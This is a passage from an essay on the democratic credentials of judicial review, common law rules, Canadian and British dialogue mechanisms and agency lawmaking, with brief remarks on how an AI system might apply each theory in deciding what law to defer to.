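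Fallon also distinguishes democratic legitimacy from political legitimacy, which covers any good reason for accepting a government's decisions. Judicial review may reduce democratic legitimacy and still increase political legitimacy, if it makes serious injustice less likely. This is a good reason to obey constitutional rulings, but not a reason to defer to them on democratic grounds. The comparison with juries also weakens such rulings as evidence of what rights people have. A jury that has doubts may acquit a defendant who is guilty. Similarly, if courts use their veto to err on the side of protection, they may strike down a law because they see a serious risk to a right, even if the law does not violate one.

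### Whether democracy means more than majority rule

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who defended judicial review, denied that it necessarily makes a country less democratic. In *Freedom's Law* (1996), as Waldron summarises it, he argued that majority voting has no authority of its own. If terrorists vote on what to do with a captive, letting the captive vote does not make the result legitimate. A majority can bind a minority only in a community that treats all its members with equal concern and respect. In his view, a court makes the community more democratic when it strikes down a statute that violates a right essential to such treatment. A mistaken ruling harms democracy, but no more than the same kind of mistake by a legislature. Dworkin concluded that democracy neither requires nor forbids giving judges the last word.

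Waldron replies that it matters who decides even when the question is about democracy itself. People would rightly object to a body that excluded women, whatever it was deciding. He agrees that voting is legitimate only among people who respect one another's rights, but takes respect to mean trying in good faith to work out what those rights are. If people had to be correct about every right, no political system would qualify.

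Dworkin argues persuasively that majority rule has preconditions. But his test makes a ruling's democratic standing depend on whether the court got the answer right, whereas deference is supposed to guide people who think the court got it wrong. An AI system that used the test would first have to decide for itself which rights democracy requires, which is the kind of judgment that proposals to take values from law are meant to spare it.

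### Readings of statutes

The objection is weaker here, because Congress can override the courts. Fallon sees no plausible complaint about legitimacy where a majority wants judicial review and a simple majority could override its results or abolish it. Waldron is less sure, and suggests that even an ordinary statute, if it serves as a bill of rights, can have so much prestige that legislators suffer politically for departing from judges' interpretation of it. Most statutes have no such prestige, but the Senate's 60-vote threshold makes any override harder, so the objection still has some force.

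Waldron does not object when a court strikes down a regulation because the statute did not authorise it, since the court is then holding officials to what the legislature decided. He leaves open the question of statutes that are old or need much interpretation. The 2025 ruling against net neutrality was close to that kind of case, because the judges relied on definitions Congress wrote in 1996.

In *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System*, Justice Antonin Scalia (1995) complained about the habits that judges bring to statutes. American law students spend their first year mainly on common law subjects, and learn to admire the judge who thinks of the best rule and then finds a way around the precedents against it. Scalia thought this attitude wrong for federal judges, who spend nearly all their time interpreting texts that other people enacted. A judge used to getting around precedents may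 do the same with statutes.

Scalia's remedy was textualism. Claremont McKenna College's *The Textualist Jurisprudence of Justice Scalia* quotes a summary by the political theorist Amy Gutmann, in which judges follow a text's original meaning rather than intentions or ideals from outside it. This gives judges less discretion, but it does not always produce one answer. In Bostock, the majority and both dissents claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of the 1964 Act but reached opposite results. Textualism also does not remove the countermajoritarian difficulty. Scalia himself cast one of the five votes for the flag burner in Texas v. Johnson. Textualism does not answer Waldron's objection to judges having the power to strike down laws, because it only addresses how they should use that power.

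### Common law

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked common law in 1792, in a reply to a judge who had praised the laws of England. He wrote that judges make law the way a man trains his dog, by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then beating it. Bentham complained that under this "dog law," people learn a rule only when a court applies it to them. Buick learned in roughly this way that it owed a duty to Donald MacPherson.

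Robert Rantoul, a Massachusetts reformer whom Scalia quotes at length, made the same charge in a Fourth of July speech in 1836. He added that a judge's sympathies in one case can influence a rule that governs many others, and that judges had built a whole system of law without the legislature's authority.

Only this last point is about democracy. The lack of warning is a problem of fairness, and legislatures can cause it too, as Parliament did when the War Damage Act wiped out existing claims. It is most serious in criminal law, where most American states no longer let judges create new offences. It still matters to an AI system instructed to obey the law, because in a new situation a court may not make the relevant rule until after someone has been harmed.

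Scalia agreed with the critics that judges make the common law. One of his examples is Hadley v. Baxendale (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering a broken shaft that was needed as the model for a new one. An English court held that someone who breaks a contract owes only for losses that both sides could reasonably have foreseen when they made it. The judges had no relevant statute to cite. In the eighteenth century, lawyers could say that judges merely discovered such rules. Once lawyers admitted that judges invent them, Scalia said, the common law's "uncomfortable relationship" to democracy became apparent.

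Yet Scalia was content to leave the common law alone. He thought it had proved a good way to develop the law in many fields, perhaps the best, and noted that one could defend it as a desirable limit on popular democracy. Neither point gives the common law democratic credentials. A better defence is that legislatures can replace it. In the nineteenth century, the New York lawyer David Dudley Field campaigned for them to replace it wholesale with codes. Scalia says the movement had little success outside the rules for conducting civil trials, but California enacted a version of Field's civil code in 1872.

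Judges can make law even where the legislature has enacted a code. California's 1872 code followed the common law rule that injured people who were partly at fault for an accident could recover nothing. In Li v. Yellow Cab Co. (1975), the state's supreme court abandoned that rule and reduced their compensation in proportion to their fault. It held that the legislature had not meant the code to stop judges from developing the law. The legislature could still have restored the old rule by passing an ordinary statute.

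A common law rule loses this defence if judges give it constitutional protection. In 1910 New York required employers in dangerous trades to compensate injured workers even when the employer was not at fault. The state's highest court struck the law down in Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co. (1911), holding that making employers pay when they were not at fault took their property without due process of law. New Yorkers had to amend the state constitution in 1913 before their legislature could safely try again.

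## Democratic defences of judicial review

Fallon defends judicial review while accepting that it may make government less democratic. Other scholars think it need not. John Hart Ely argued that judges can make a democracy work better by keeping its elections fair. Canadian scholars argued that a ruling is compatible with democracy if the legislature can respond to it. A third group, mostly American, held that the public plays a large part in deciding what the constitution means, and that courts can take part without having the final say. Each of these arguments provides a democratic defence for only some rulings.

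### Keeping the political process open

Ely's theory builds on footnote four of United States v. Carolene Products Co. (1938), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on interstate shipments of skimmed milk mixed with vegetable oil. The Court had largely stopped striking down economic regulation the year before, and it now presumed such laws constitutional. In the footnote, Justice Harlan Stone suggested that three kinds of law might deserve less trust: those that conflict on their face with a specific constitutional prohibition, such as those in the Bill of Rights; those that restrict the political processes people normally use to get bad laws repealed; and those that reflect prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities".

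In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), Ely turned the footnote's last two suggestions into a general account of what judges are for. He thought voters and their representatives should choose a society's values. But voters cannot rely on politicians to correct the rules of elections, because those politicians won under them. Ely compared a judge to a referee, who steps in when one team gains an unfair advantage but not when the wrong team scores.

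Ely described two kinds of unfair advantage. People in power may block the channels of political change so that they stay in power. Or a majority's representatives may keep disadvantaging a minority out of hostility. They can do this even though the minority's members can vote and speak, because no other group will trade support with it. Ely thought judges could correct both problems because they do not need to win elections, the same fact that Bickel saw as the difficulty with judicial review.

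Under the theory, judges should also leave some questions to legislatures. Ely favoured liberal abortion laws, but in 1973 he attacked Roe v. Wade because he found no basis for it in the Constitution. By his later theory, abortion was a question of values on which both sides could vote and organise, so legislatures should have settled it.

Reynolds v. Sims (1964) is a good example of the kind of ruling Ely defended. Alabama's constitution required the legislature to redraw its districts every ten years, but the legislature had not done so since 1901. By 1960 the largest state senate district had about 41 times as many people as the smallest, and each elected one senator. About a quarter of the population could elect a majority of either house. City voters could not fix this by voting, because many of the legislators who would have had to change the map owed their seats to it. The Supreme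 Court held, eight to one, that both houses of a state legislature must have districts of roughly equal population.

States redrew their districts within a few years. Stephen Ansolabehere, Alan Gerber and James Snyder estimated in 2002 that this shifted about $7 billion a year in state funds from previously overrepresented counties to previously underrepresented ones. The shift is good evidence that the old maps had kept voters from getting what they would otherwise have won through politics.

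The Court declined to play the same role in Rucho v. Common Cause (2019). Voters had challenged congressional maps drawn by Republicans in North Carolina and Democrats in Maryland. A leader of the North Carolina redistricting said he wanted a map that would elect ten Republicans and three Democrats because he did not think one that would elect eleven Republicans and two Democrats was possible. Republicans won ten of the state's 13 seats in 2016 with about 53 percent of the vote.

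Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that federal courts could not rule on partisan gerrymanders, though he did not defend them. Judges can check by arithmetic whether districts have equal populations, but he thought that deciding how much partisan advantage is too much would require a theory of fair representation that the Constitution does not supply. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the four dissenters that lower courts had already found workable standards, and that politicians who benefit from a gerrymander are unlikely to end it.

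Roberts pointed to other remedies, including state constitutions, independent commissions and Congress. Some states have used them, but they depend on restraint from people with a motive to cheat. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their congressional map mid-decade to win up to five more seats. California's voters then replaced their independent commission's map with one designed to gain about as many seats for Democrats.

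Rucho poses a problem for anyone who accepts Ely's theory and wants to defer to statutes. If legislators have drawn districts that protect them from the voters, the statutes they pass have weaker democratic credentials, so Ely's reason for trusting judges in such cases is also a reason to trust legislatures less.

### Whether judges can protect the process without choosing values

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, objected in 1980 that nobody can recognise a fair process without first making judgments about values. A judge deciding who should vote and how much each vote should count needs some view of what people are owed. The problem is worse when judges try to identify prejudice, because every law puts somebody at a disadvantage. Laws against burglary burden burglars, who have little political influence. To say that a law against gay sex reflects prejudice but a law against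 burglary does not, a judge must first decide that there is nothing wrong with gay sex.

Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly (1964), decided on the same day as Reynolds, supports Tribe. In 1962 Colorado's voters had approved a plan that based only one house of the legislature on population. The plan won about 64 percent of the vote and a majority in every county, and voters could have changed it later through a ballot initiative. The Court struck it down. The channels of change were open in Colorado and a majority had used them, so the Court was enforcing equal voting power as a value in its own right.

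Tribe's objection narrows Ely's theory but does not defeat it. Judges who decide that everyone should have an equal vote are making a value judgment, but most people who accept democracy already share it. Such judges intrude less than judges who decide how people should live. The theory helps much less when the dispute is over whether a group deserves protection at all, since Ely wanted elected representatives to settle such questions.

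Bruce Ackerman attacked the phrase "discrete and insular" in *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985). A group is discrete if outsiders can easily identify its members, and insular if its members mostly deal with one another. Ackerman argued that these features often help a group in politics, because its members can find each other, persuade each other to contribute and punish those who don't. They also tend to live in the same places, where their votes can decide elections.

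On this account, the groups that need help are the "anonymous and diffuse". Poor people live everywhere, belong to many other groups and rarely organise as poor people. In 1985 gay people could often hide that they were gay, and many avoided open political action because it would expose them. Judges following footnote four would wrongly look for groups that are "discrete and insular" instead.

Ackerman's argument assumes that a minority can vote and that other groups will bargain with it. Neither was true of Black citizens in most of Alabama before 1965. But once a group can vote, its visibility is weak evidence that it lacks political power. A court would do better to ask whether the group has been able to win allies.

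### Dialogue between courts and legislatures

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, allows courts to strike down statutes. The best-known democratic defence of this power in Canada is Hogg and Bushell's *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures* (1997), which argued that judicial review is much less troubling if an ordinary statute can reverse, modify or avoid the court's ruling. In that case, the court makes legislators pay more attention to rights, but the legislators still decide what to do.

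The study covered 65 cases in which courts had struck down a law under the Charter. In 44 of them, the legislature then amended the law, usually with fairly minor changes that kept its original purpose. Counting every kind of response, including repeal, raises the share from about two-thirds to 80 percent. Most responses came within two years.

Canada's tobacco advertising cases show how the exchange works. Section 1 of the Charter permits reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them, so courts often accept a law's aim but object to its methods. In RJR-MacDonald v. Canada (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a near-total ban on cigarette advertising because the government had not shown that a narrower ban would fail. In 1997, Parliament passed a narrower ban that allowed some factual advertising to adults but prohibited advertising that associated smoking with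 an attractive way of life or appealed to young people. The Court unanimously upheld the main restrictions in 2007.

The 1997 Act has unusually good democratic credentials. Elected legislators passed it after a court had explained what was wrong with their first attempt, and the court then upheld it. The 1995 ruling has weaker credentials on its own, but it left Parliament able to pursue its aim.

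Hogg and Bushell acknowledged that legislatures cannot always reply. A court may find a law's purpose unconstitutional, which leaves nothing to redraft, or the legislature may be too divided to act. After the Court struck down Canada's abortion law in 1988, the House of Commons passed a replacement, but it failed on a tied vote in the Senate in 1991. The ruling stood because no replacement could win a majority in both houses, much as American rulings stand when a bill responding to them cannot get 60 votes in the Senate.

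### The notwithstanding clause

Section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause, also gives legislatures a more direct way to answer court rulings. With only a simple majority, a legislature can declare that a statute will operate despite certain Charter rights, including free expression, religious freedom and equality. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, so voters get a chance to elect a new legislature before any renewal.

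According to *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026), legislatures used the notwithstanding clause only a handful of times between the late 1980s and 2018. Since then Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan have used it more freely, for laws that stop education workers from striking, restrict gender-affirming health care for young people, or require parents' consent before schools use a pupil's preferred pronouns. Public pressure has sometimes checked its use. Ontario repealed its 2022 law against an education workers' strike within two weeks, after other unions threatened to strike too.

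Quebec's secularism law, Bill 21, lasted longer. It bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Wells (2026) explains in *The Supreme Court's dissenters on the law's "terrible dilemma"* that in practice it mainly keeps Muslim women who cover their heads from teaching in public schools. The legislature invoked the notwithstanding clause when it passed the law in 2019, and has renewed the declaration once.

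On November 27, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Quebec's secularism law in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*. Six of the seven judges held that Quebec had validly used its power under section 33 of the Charter to override rights. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature does not need to wait for a court to rule against it, or to show that it has a good reason, before using this power (quoted in CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law*, 2026). He thought section 33 left legislatures to judge the merits of using it.

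This is a problem for the dialogue theory because a legislature that uses the clause in advance has no court ruling to respond to. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, takes Quebec's pre-emptive use of the clause as an implicit admission that the law violated rights. It may have been, but a legislature could also use the clause because it disagrees in good faith with how judges are likely to interpret those rights, which is the kind of disagreement Waldron's argument depends on. If no court explains its view, voters have less information for judging which motive the legislature had.

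Four judges would have allowed courts to declare that a law violates Charter rights even while the notwithstanding clause keeps it in force. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that citizens learn from such declarations which rights their representatives have overridden, and can take this into account at the next election. Three of the judges would have made a declaration about Bill 21. The fourth, Justice Sheilah Martin, saw no need for one because she would have struck the law down on other grounds.

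For that reason, Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the ruling makes courts' power to issue declarations binding law. Nine judges are due to hear a Saskatchewan case on the same question in March 2027, and three of them have not yet given their views on it. Their decision will determine how much dialogue between courts and legislatures remains when a legislature uses the notwithstanding clause before a court has ruled.

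Quebec's voters have had one chance to respond, and they re-elected the government that passed the law. *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a hostile commentary on the Canadian legal blog Double Aspect, calls this result "ugly". The law did not cost the government its majority, but people vote on many issues at once, and the women who lost their chance to teach were a small part of the electorate. Ely's theory would support judicial protection for them if the law reflected hostility towards their religion. The dialogue theory gives the majority the last word if it renews its decision every five years.

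Canada's section 33 lets politicians override judges on religion and equality, but not on the right to vote or to sit in a legislature, where Ely thought politicians had the strongest motive to protect themselves. All seven judges therefore agreed that Bill 21 could not stop members of Quebec's legislature from covering their faces. Earlier in 2026, in its *Reasons for judgment on appeal* (2026), the same court confirmed that Quebec had violated the right to vote by passing a law that interrupted the redrawing of electoral districts.

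### Declarations of incompatibility in Britain

Under the Human Rights Act 1998, in force since 2000, British courts can issue a declaration of incompatibility when a statute conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights. This power resembles the one the Canadian judges had in mind. In December 2004, the House of Lords issued such a declaration about a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, but not British citizens who posed the same threat. The detainees stayed in custody, but within three months Parliament replaced detention with restrictions on movement and contact that could also apply to citizens.

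Parliament can also refuse to change the law after a declaration. In 2007 a Scottish court made a declaration about the ban on voting by convicted prisoners. In 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. Parliament did not amend the Act, though the government later allowed a few prisoners on temporary release to vote.

The same issue ended differently in Canada. After courts struck down a ban on voting by all prisoners, Parliament limited it to those serving two years or more. The Supreme Court struck down the narrower ban by five votes to four in 2002, and Parliament could not use section 33 to override the ruling because that section does not apply to the right to vote. The Canadian ruling did more than the British one for people whom the legislature had shut out of elections, but it was harder for the legislature to answer, and these two strengths are hard to combine in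 a single ruling.

### Whether dialogue is only compliance

Critics of the dialogue theory say that a legislature that amends a law to satisfy a court is obeying the court. Andrew Petter, a law professor and former attorney general of British Columbia, objected in *Taking Dialogue Theory Much too Seriously* (2007) that frequent legislative responses do not show that Canada has a weaker form of judicial review than the United States. A high response rate could even mean the opposite, since legislatures would also respond promptly to a court they had to obey.

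Later counts partly support the critics. Of 69 legislative responses to the Supreme Court's Charter rulings between 1982 and 2009, only 12 departed in any way from the policy the Court had set. Between 2010 and 2023, legislatures complied in 28 of 30 cases. The two exceptions concerned sex work and assisted dying, and in both, well-organised interest groups had supported the original law.

These counts cannot show why legislatures complied. Some legislators may have been persuaded by the court and others may have felt they had no choice, but the resulting statutes would look the same. Where section 33 was available, legislatures could have refused, though refusing would have hurt them politically. But even a free choice to comply usually leaves the court to decide what the right means. Hogg and Bushell accepted this in a 2007 article with Wade Wright, where they wrote that judges should have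 the final authority to interpret the Charter.

A court can leave legislators more room to disagree if it accepts their reasonable replies to its rulings. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled, by five votes to four, on when a man accused of sexual assault could obtain his accuser's counselling records. Parliament responded with stricter rules that were closer to the dissenters' view, and in 1999 the Court upheld them. Rosalind Dixon, in *The Supreme Court of Canada, Charter Dialogue, and Deference* (2009), argues that courts should generally defer to reasonable legislative responses like this one. She also defends the courts' first intervention as a way to overcome blockages in the legislative process, which brings her close to Ely. Her approach lets legislators do more than comply, but it depends on judges being willing to defer.

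### Popular constitutionalism

Larry Kramer went further in *The People Themselves* (2004), a history of judicial review. He argued that Americans of the founding period regarded the Constitution as law that the people had made and would enforce themselves. They enforced it through elections, petitions and juries, and sometimes by taking to the streets. Courts could refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute, but nobody had to treat their interpretation as final.

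Kramer did not object to judicial review itself, only to judicial supremacy, the idea that everyone must accept the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution. He wanted the justices to see the public roughly as lower-court judges see the Supreme Court. They would interpret the Constitution as best they could, knowing that the public might reverse them. Congress could put pressure on the Court by changing its size, budget or jurisdiction, among other methods.

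The Sedition Act of 1798 shows what he had in mind. It made false and malicious criticism of the government a crime, and Federalist judges enforced it against newspaper editors who supported Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson's party campaigned against the Act as unconstitutional and won the election of 1800. The Act expired without any court having struck it down, Jefferson pardoned those convicted, and Congress later repaid some of their fines.

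In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court wrote that the attack on the Sedition Act of 1798 had "carried the day in the court of history". The Court relied partly on that history when it made it much harder for public officials to sue their critics, by requiring them to prove that a critic knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. No legislature had voted for this rule, but the Court developed it from a principle that voters and politicians had acted on since 1800.

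The Yale law professors Robert Post and Reva Siegel gave courts a larger part in their theory of "democratic constitutionalism". In *Roe Rage* (2007), they argued that judges need public confidence to keep their authority, while citizens need courts to enforce rights. People who dislike a ruling organise, argue about what the Constitution means, and vote for politicians who will appoint different judges. Post and Siegel regarded this backlash as a normal way for citizens to keep constitutional law responsive to them, and thought judges should not avoid controversial rulings just to prevent it.

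Siegel's main example was equality between women and men. In 1972 Congress sent the states an Equal Rights Amendment that would have banned sex discrimination by government. Thirty-five states had ratified it by the 1982 deadline, three fewer than required. Over the same period, the Supreme Court began to strike down laws that treated the sexes differently. In Craig v. Boren (1976), it rejected an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Siegel argued that the campaigns for and against the amendment both shaped these rulings. The Court moved towards equality, but in 1981 it still allowed Congress to require only men to register for conscription, an issue that opponents of the amendment had emphasised.

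### How anyone knows what the people have decided

The same example shows that democratic constitutionalism provides no way to choose between conflicting readings of the political record. Two-thirds of each house of Congress and most states approved the amendment, which suggests broad support for equality, but it fell short of ratification. Siegel can read this as a public commitment that judges were right to recognise, while a critic can read it as a refusal that judges ignored.

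In 2005, Larry Alexander and Lawrence Solum similarly complained that Kramer's book never makes clear what popular interpretation would mean in practice. A single constitutional issue rarely decides an election. Robert Dahl and Barry Friedman looked to the long-term relationship between the Court and public opinion, but the Court's agreement with public opinion is different from a decision by the people.

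It is also hard to say who "the people" are. After Brown v. Board of Education, 101 members of Congress from the South signed a manifesto in 1956 condemning the ruling as an abuse of judicial power. Arkansas's governor used the state's National Guard to keep Black students out of a Little Rock school in 1957. The Supreme Court answered in Cooper v. Aaron (1958) that its reading of the Constitution bound state officials. Kramer treats that statement as a high point of judicial supremacy. But the officials resisting Brown claimed to speak for the people in states where most Black citizens could not vote.

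The movement against Roe v. Wade organised for decades, won elections and helped change the Supreme Court's membership before the justices overruled Roe in 2022. This is the route that Post and Siegel described. If political success is enough to make a ruling democratic, the people decided against a right to abortion. Otherwise, defenders of the theory need another test, which they would also have to apply to the victories they like.

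### Which rulings each defence supports

Under Ely's theory, the rulings with the strongest democratic credentials are those that protect voting, political speech and groups that cannot get a fair hearing. Reynolds v. Sims and Brown are clear examples. Texas v. Johnson also has strong credentials, because the right to burn a flag protects people who want to attack the government in power, however unpopular they are. Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co., in which New York's highest court struck down a workers' compensation law, has weak credentials because employers had no trouble making themselves heard in the legislature.

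On the dialogue theory, a ruling's democratic credentials depend less on its subject than on whether a legislature can answer it with an ordinary statute. Common law rules and readings of statutes usually pass this test, at least in principle, and so do Canadian rulings that section 33 can override. Most American constitutional rulings fail it, but some leave legislatures room to reply. In Furman v. Georgia (1972), the Supreme Court struck down death penalty laws that let juries impose the penalty almost at random. Thirty-five states passed new ones, and in Gregg v. Georgia (1976) the Court upheld Georgia's, which gave juries more guidance. The requirement that juries be guided has better credentials than Furman had alone, because legislatures helped work out how to meet it. Texas v. Johnson has poor credentials on this theory, because the Court rejected Congress's reply.

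Under popular constitutionalism, a rule has a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy if it has survived a long public argument and politicians of different parties now accept it. The rejection of the Sedition Act has a strong claim by this standard, and the rulings against sex discrimination have a good one. A new ruling has little claim while the public is still arguing about the issue, even if the judges were unanimous.

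An AI system could use public records to check much of what the dialogue theory requires, since they show whether a legislature had the power to reply and what it did. Ely's theory would be harder to apply outside voting cases, because the system would have to judge whether a group lost because of prejudice or because other people had good reasons to disagree. To apply popular constitutionalism, it would have to decide when a public argument was over, and historians still disagree about that long afterwards.

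## The case against lawmaking by agencies

Critics of agency lawmaking object that it lets legislators avoid the decisions voters elected them to make. A member of Congress can vote for clean air and leave an agency to decide who must pay for it. Voters who dislike the agency's decision cannot vote out its staff, and their representative can truthfully say that Congress did not make that decision.

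David Schoenbrod, a law professor, developed this argument in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993). In the 1970s he had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get lead out of gasoline. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let legislators take credit for promising healthy air, but left the EPA to decide how much lead refiners could use. The agency did not order its deepest cut until 1985. Schoenbrod thinks Congress would have acted sooner if it had been unable to delegate the decision.

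Philip Hamburger, a legal historian at Columbia, goes further in *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* (2014). He compares agency rules to the proclamations by which James I of England claimed to make law without Parliament, a power that English judges denied him in 1610. The comparison is imperfect, because an American agency needs a statute authorizing its rules and James had none. In later work Hamburger also objects on grounds of equality, arguing that Congress handed more of its power to agencies as more Americans won the right to vote, so new voters helped elect a legislature that decided less.

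*Gundy v. United States*, a 2019 Supreme Court case on registering sex offenders, illustrates these critics' concern. Gorsuch (2019) recounts that Congress could not agree on what to do about the roughly 500,000 people convicted before the registration law passed, so it left the question to the Attorney General. For six months the government did not require any of them to register, and then it required all of them to. Later Attorneys General exempted some. Herman Gundy, convicted in 2005, faced up to ten more years in prison for breaking a rule written by the Attorney General rather than Congress.

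Gorsuch argued that legislators could claim credit for dealing with the problem and blame the Attorney General for how he handled it. He also argued that a statute needs broad support, and this point does not depend on elections. A bill's supporters may need the votes of even an unpopular minority to pass it. An official acting alone can make a rule without anyone's agreement, and a successor can reverse it just as easily.

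Some critics of lawmaking by agencies borrow from the law on agents who act for someone else. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress holds power the people delegated to it, and so cannot delegate that power again without the people's consent. These critics hold that the authority to make law stops at the legislature, which contradicts the German idea of a chain of legitimation that extends to officials.

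### Whether voters would notice

A reply to Gorsuch on the Election Law Blog, posted the day the Court decided Gundy, uses evidence about voters. Few voters know the provision on earlier offenders exists. Those who do will probably judge it by their party loyalties, may not know who is responsible for it, and will vote on other grounds anyway. This would be true even if Congress had given the Attorney General detailed instructions. The reply concludes that legislators are never very accountable, and that the wording of a statute hardly changes that.

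This argument is persuasive about obscure provisions, which make up most of what Congress enacts. It is less persuasive about a vote to raise taxes or close power plants, which an opponent can use in an advertisement. The evidence also weakens the case for statutes. If voters rarely punish legislators for what a statute says, the need to face re-election gives statutes less of an advantage over regulations. But Gorsuch's argument about broad agreement still holds, since a bill needs a majority in both houses whether or not voters are paying attention.

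### The nondelegation doctrine

Three legal doctrines address the critics' worry. The nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to others, is the most direct, because a court that applies it strikes down the statute itself.

The modern test comes from J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States (1928). A tariff law required the president to adjust the duty on a product to equalise the costs of making it in America and abroad. President Calvin Coolidge had used the law to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound, and an importer sued. The Court upheld the law because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow.

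To apply the test, a court first asks what policy the statute sets for the agency and then where the agency's power ends. The Supreme Court majority in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) said that Congress must make clear both "the general policy" and "the boundaries" of the authority it delegates. A statute that makes both clear passes, even if it leaves the agency a great deal of choice within those boundaries.

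The Court has found a violation only twice, both times in 1935, as the *Harvard Law Review* notes in its comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Both rulings concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Act let the president ban interstate shipments of oil that producers had pumped in excess of state quotas, but gave him no guidance on when to do so. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. Justice Benjamin Cardozo called this "delegation running riot". New York poultry butchers, not officials, had written the code for their own trade, and it often made it a crime to let customers pick out individual chickens.

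Since then the Court has accepted very general instructions. It let Congress tell one agency to license broadcasters in the "public interest" and another to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". In Gundy, four justices upheld the statute by reading it narrowly, as an order to register earlier offenders as soon as feasible. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would be willing to reconsider the doctrine in another case.

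Gorsuch wanted to replace the test with older, stricter limits. Congress itself would have to make the policy decisions about private conduct. It could let officials fill in details or find the facts on which a rule depended. For example, Congress allowed the Brooklyn Bridge on the condition that the Secretary of War found it would not obstruct shipping. Congress could also give officials discretion over matters that already belonged to their branch, such as foreign affairs. But policy decisions are hard to tell from details. Gorsuch treated the power to regulate the use of public forests as a detail, though ranchers who grazed sheep there probably thought it important.

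Consumers' Research gave the Court a chance to adopt something like this. Congress had told the FCC to charge telecommunications companies enough to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, but had set no rate or ceiling. The Court upheld the arrangement under the existing test by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that an instruction to raise a "sufficient" sum also forbids raising more than that. Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Alito, dissented, arguing that a power resembling taxation needs firmer limits.

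Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority, but he agreed with Gorsuch that the larger the power, the less discretion Congress may leave, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. Kavanaugh was also more doubtful about delegations to independent agencies than to those the president directs. That distinction depends on how far presidents may control independent agencies, the issue in Trump v. Slaughter. Keane (2026), in *Nondelegation After Loper Bright*, urges the Court to make the test stricter and to end the practice, used in Gundy, of saving statutes by reading them narrowly. So far the justices have not done so.

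### Delegation at the founding

Gorsuch's argument relies heavily on what the framers of the Constitution believed, and legal scholars disagree about that. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argue in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021) that the founding generation had no nondelegation doctrine. Gorsuch quotes John Locke, who wrote that a legislature cannot transfer the power of making laws to other hands. Mortenson and Bagley read Locke and his American followers as objecting to a legislature giving its power away for good, but not to it letting an official use some of that power, because the legislature could take it back.

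They point to laws passed by early Congresses. A 1790 statute required traders with Native American tribes to follow whatever rules the president prescribed. Other laws let the president write the regulations for military pensions and let officials grant patents for inventions they thought "sufficiently useful and important".

Ilan Wurman answers in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) that many of these laws concerned foreign relations, public money or other subjects on which the executive already had some authority, and did not let officials write rules for citizens' private conduct at home. He also cites a 1791 debate in which the House rejected a proposal to let the president choose post road routes. Several members said the Constitution left that choice to Congress. Mortenson and Bagley think the members may simply have wanted to keep control of the routes, and note that Congress soon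 let the Postmaster General extend them by contract.

Nicholas Parrillo, a legal historian at Yale, found a case that is hard to reconcile with Wurman's distinction. In 1798 Congress taxed houses and land throughout the country and let federal boards raise or lower the valuations of entire districts as they thought "just and equitable". The boards' decisions determined how much ordinary property owners owed.

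In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs, Gorsuch also cited the post roads vote, along with a 1798 bill letting the president raise an army of up to 10,000 men. Four representatives called that bill an unconstitutional delegation. It passed, but Gorsuch thought it significant that no member replied that Congress could delegate whatever it liked. Thomas, his usual ally on this subject, read the history differently. He argued that the doctrine covers only rules about depriving people of life, liberty or property, so Congress could hand all its power over tariffs to the president.

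Some early legislators believed that Congress could delegate only so much of its power, but the historical record is poor evidence for any particular limit, and early Congresses delegated more than Gorsuch's account suggests. Whether and where the founders limited delegation may decide cases for judges who follow the Constitution's original meaning. It matters less to whether a regulation has democratic credentials today, since most adults in 1791 could not vote for the Congress whose powers the founders were guarding.

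### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine limits what an agency can do under a statute without striking the statute down. A court first asks whether the agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, especially one it has not used before. If so, the agency must show that Congress clearly authorised its action, and a plausible reading of the statute is not enough.

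The Supreme Court first used the major questions doctrine by name in West Virginia v. EPA (2022). The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually taken this to mean equipment or methods that would make a plant run more cleanly. Its 2015 Clean Power Plan set limits that coal plants could in practice meet only by generating less electricity or paying for cleaner generation elsewhere. The Court accepted that the word "system" could cover this, but held by six votes to three that Congress would have been clearer if it had meant to let the EPA move the country away from coal.

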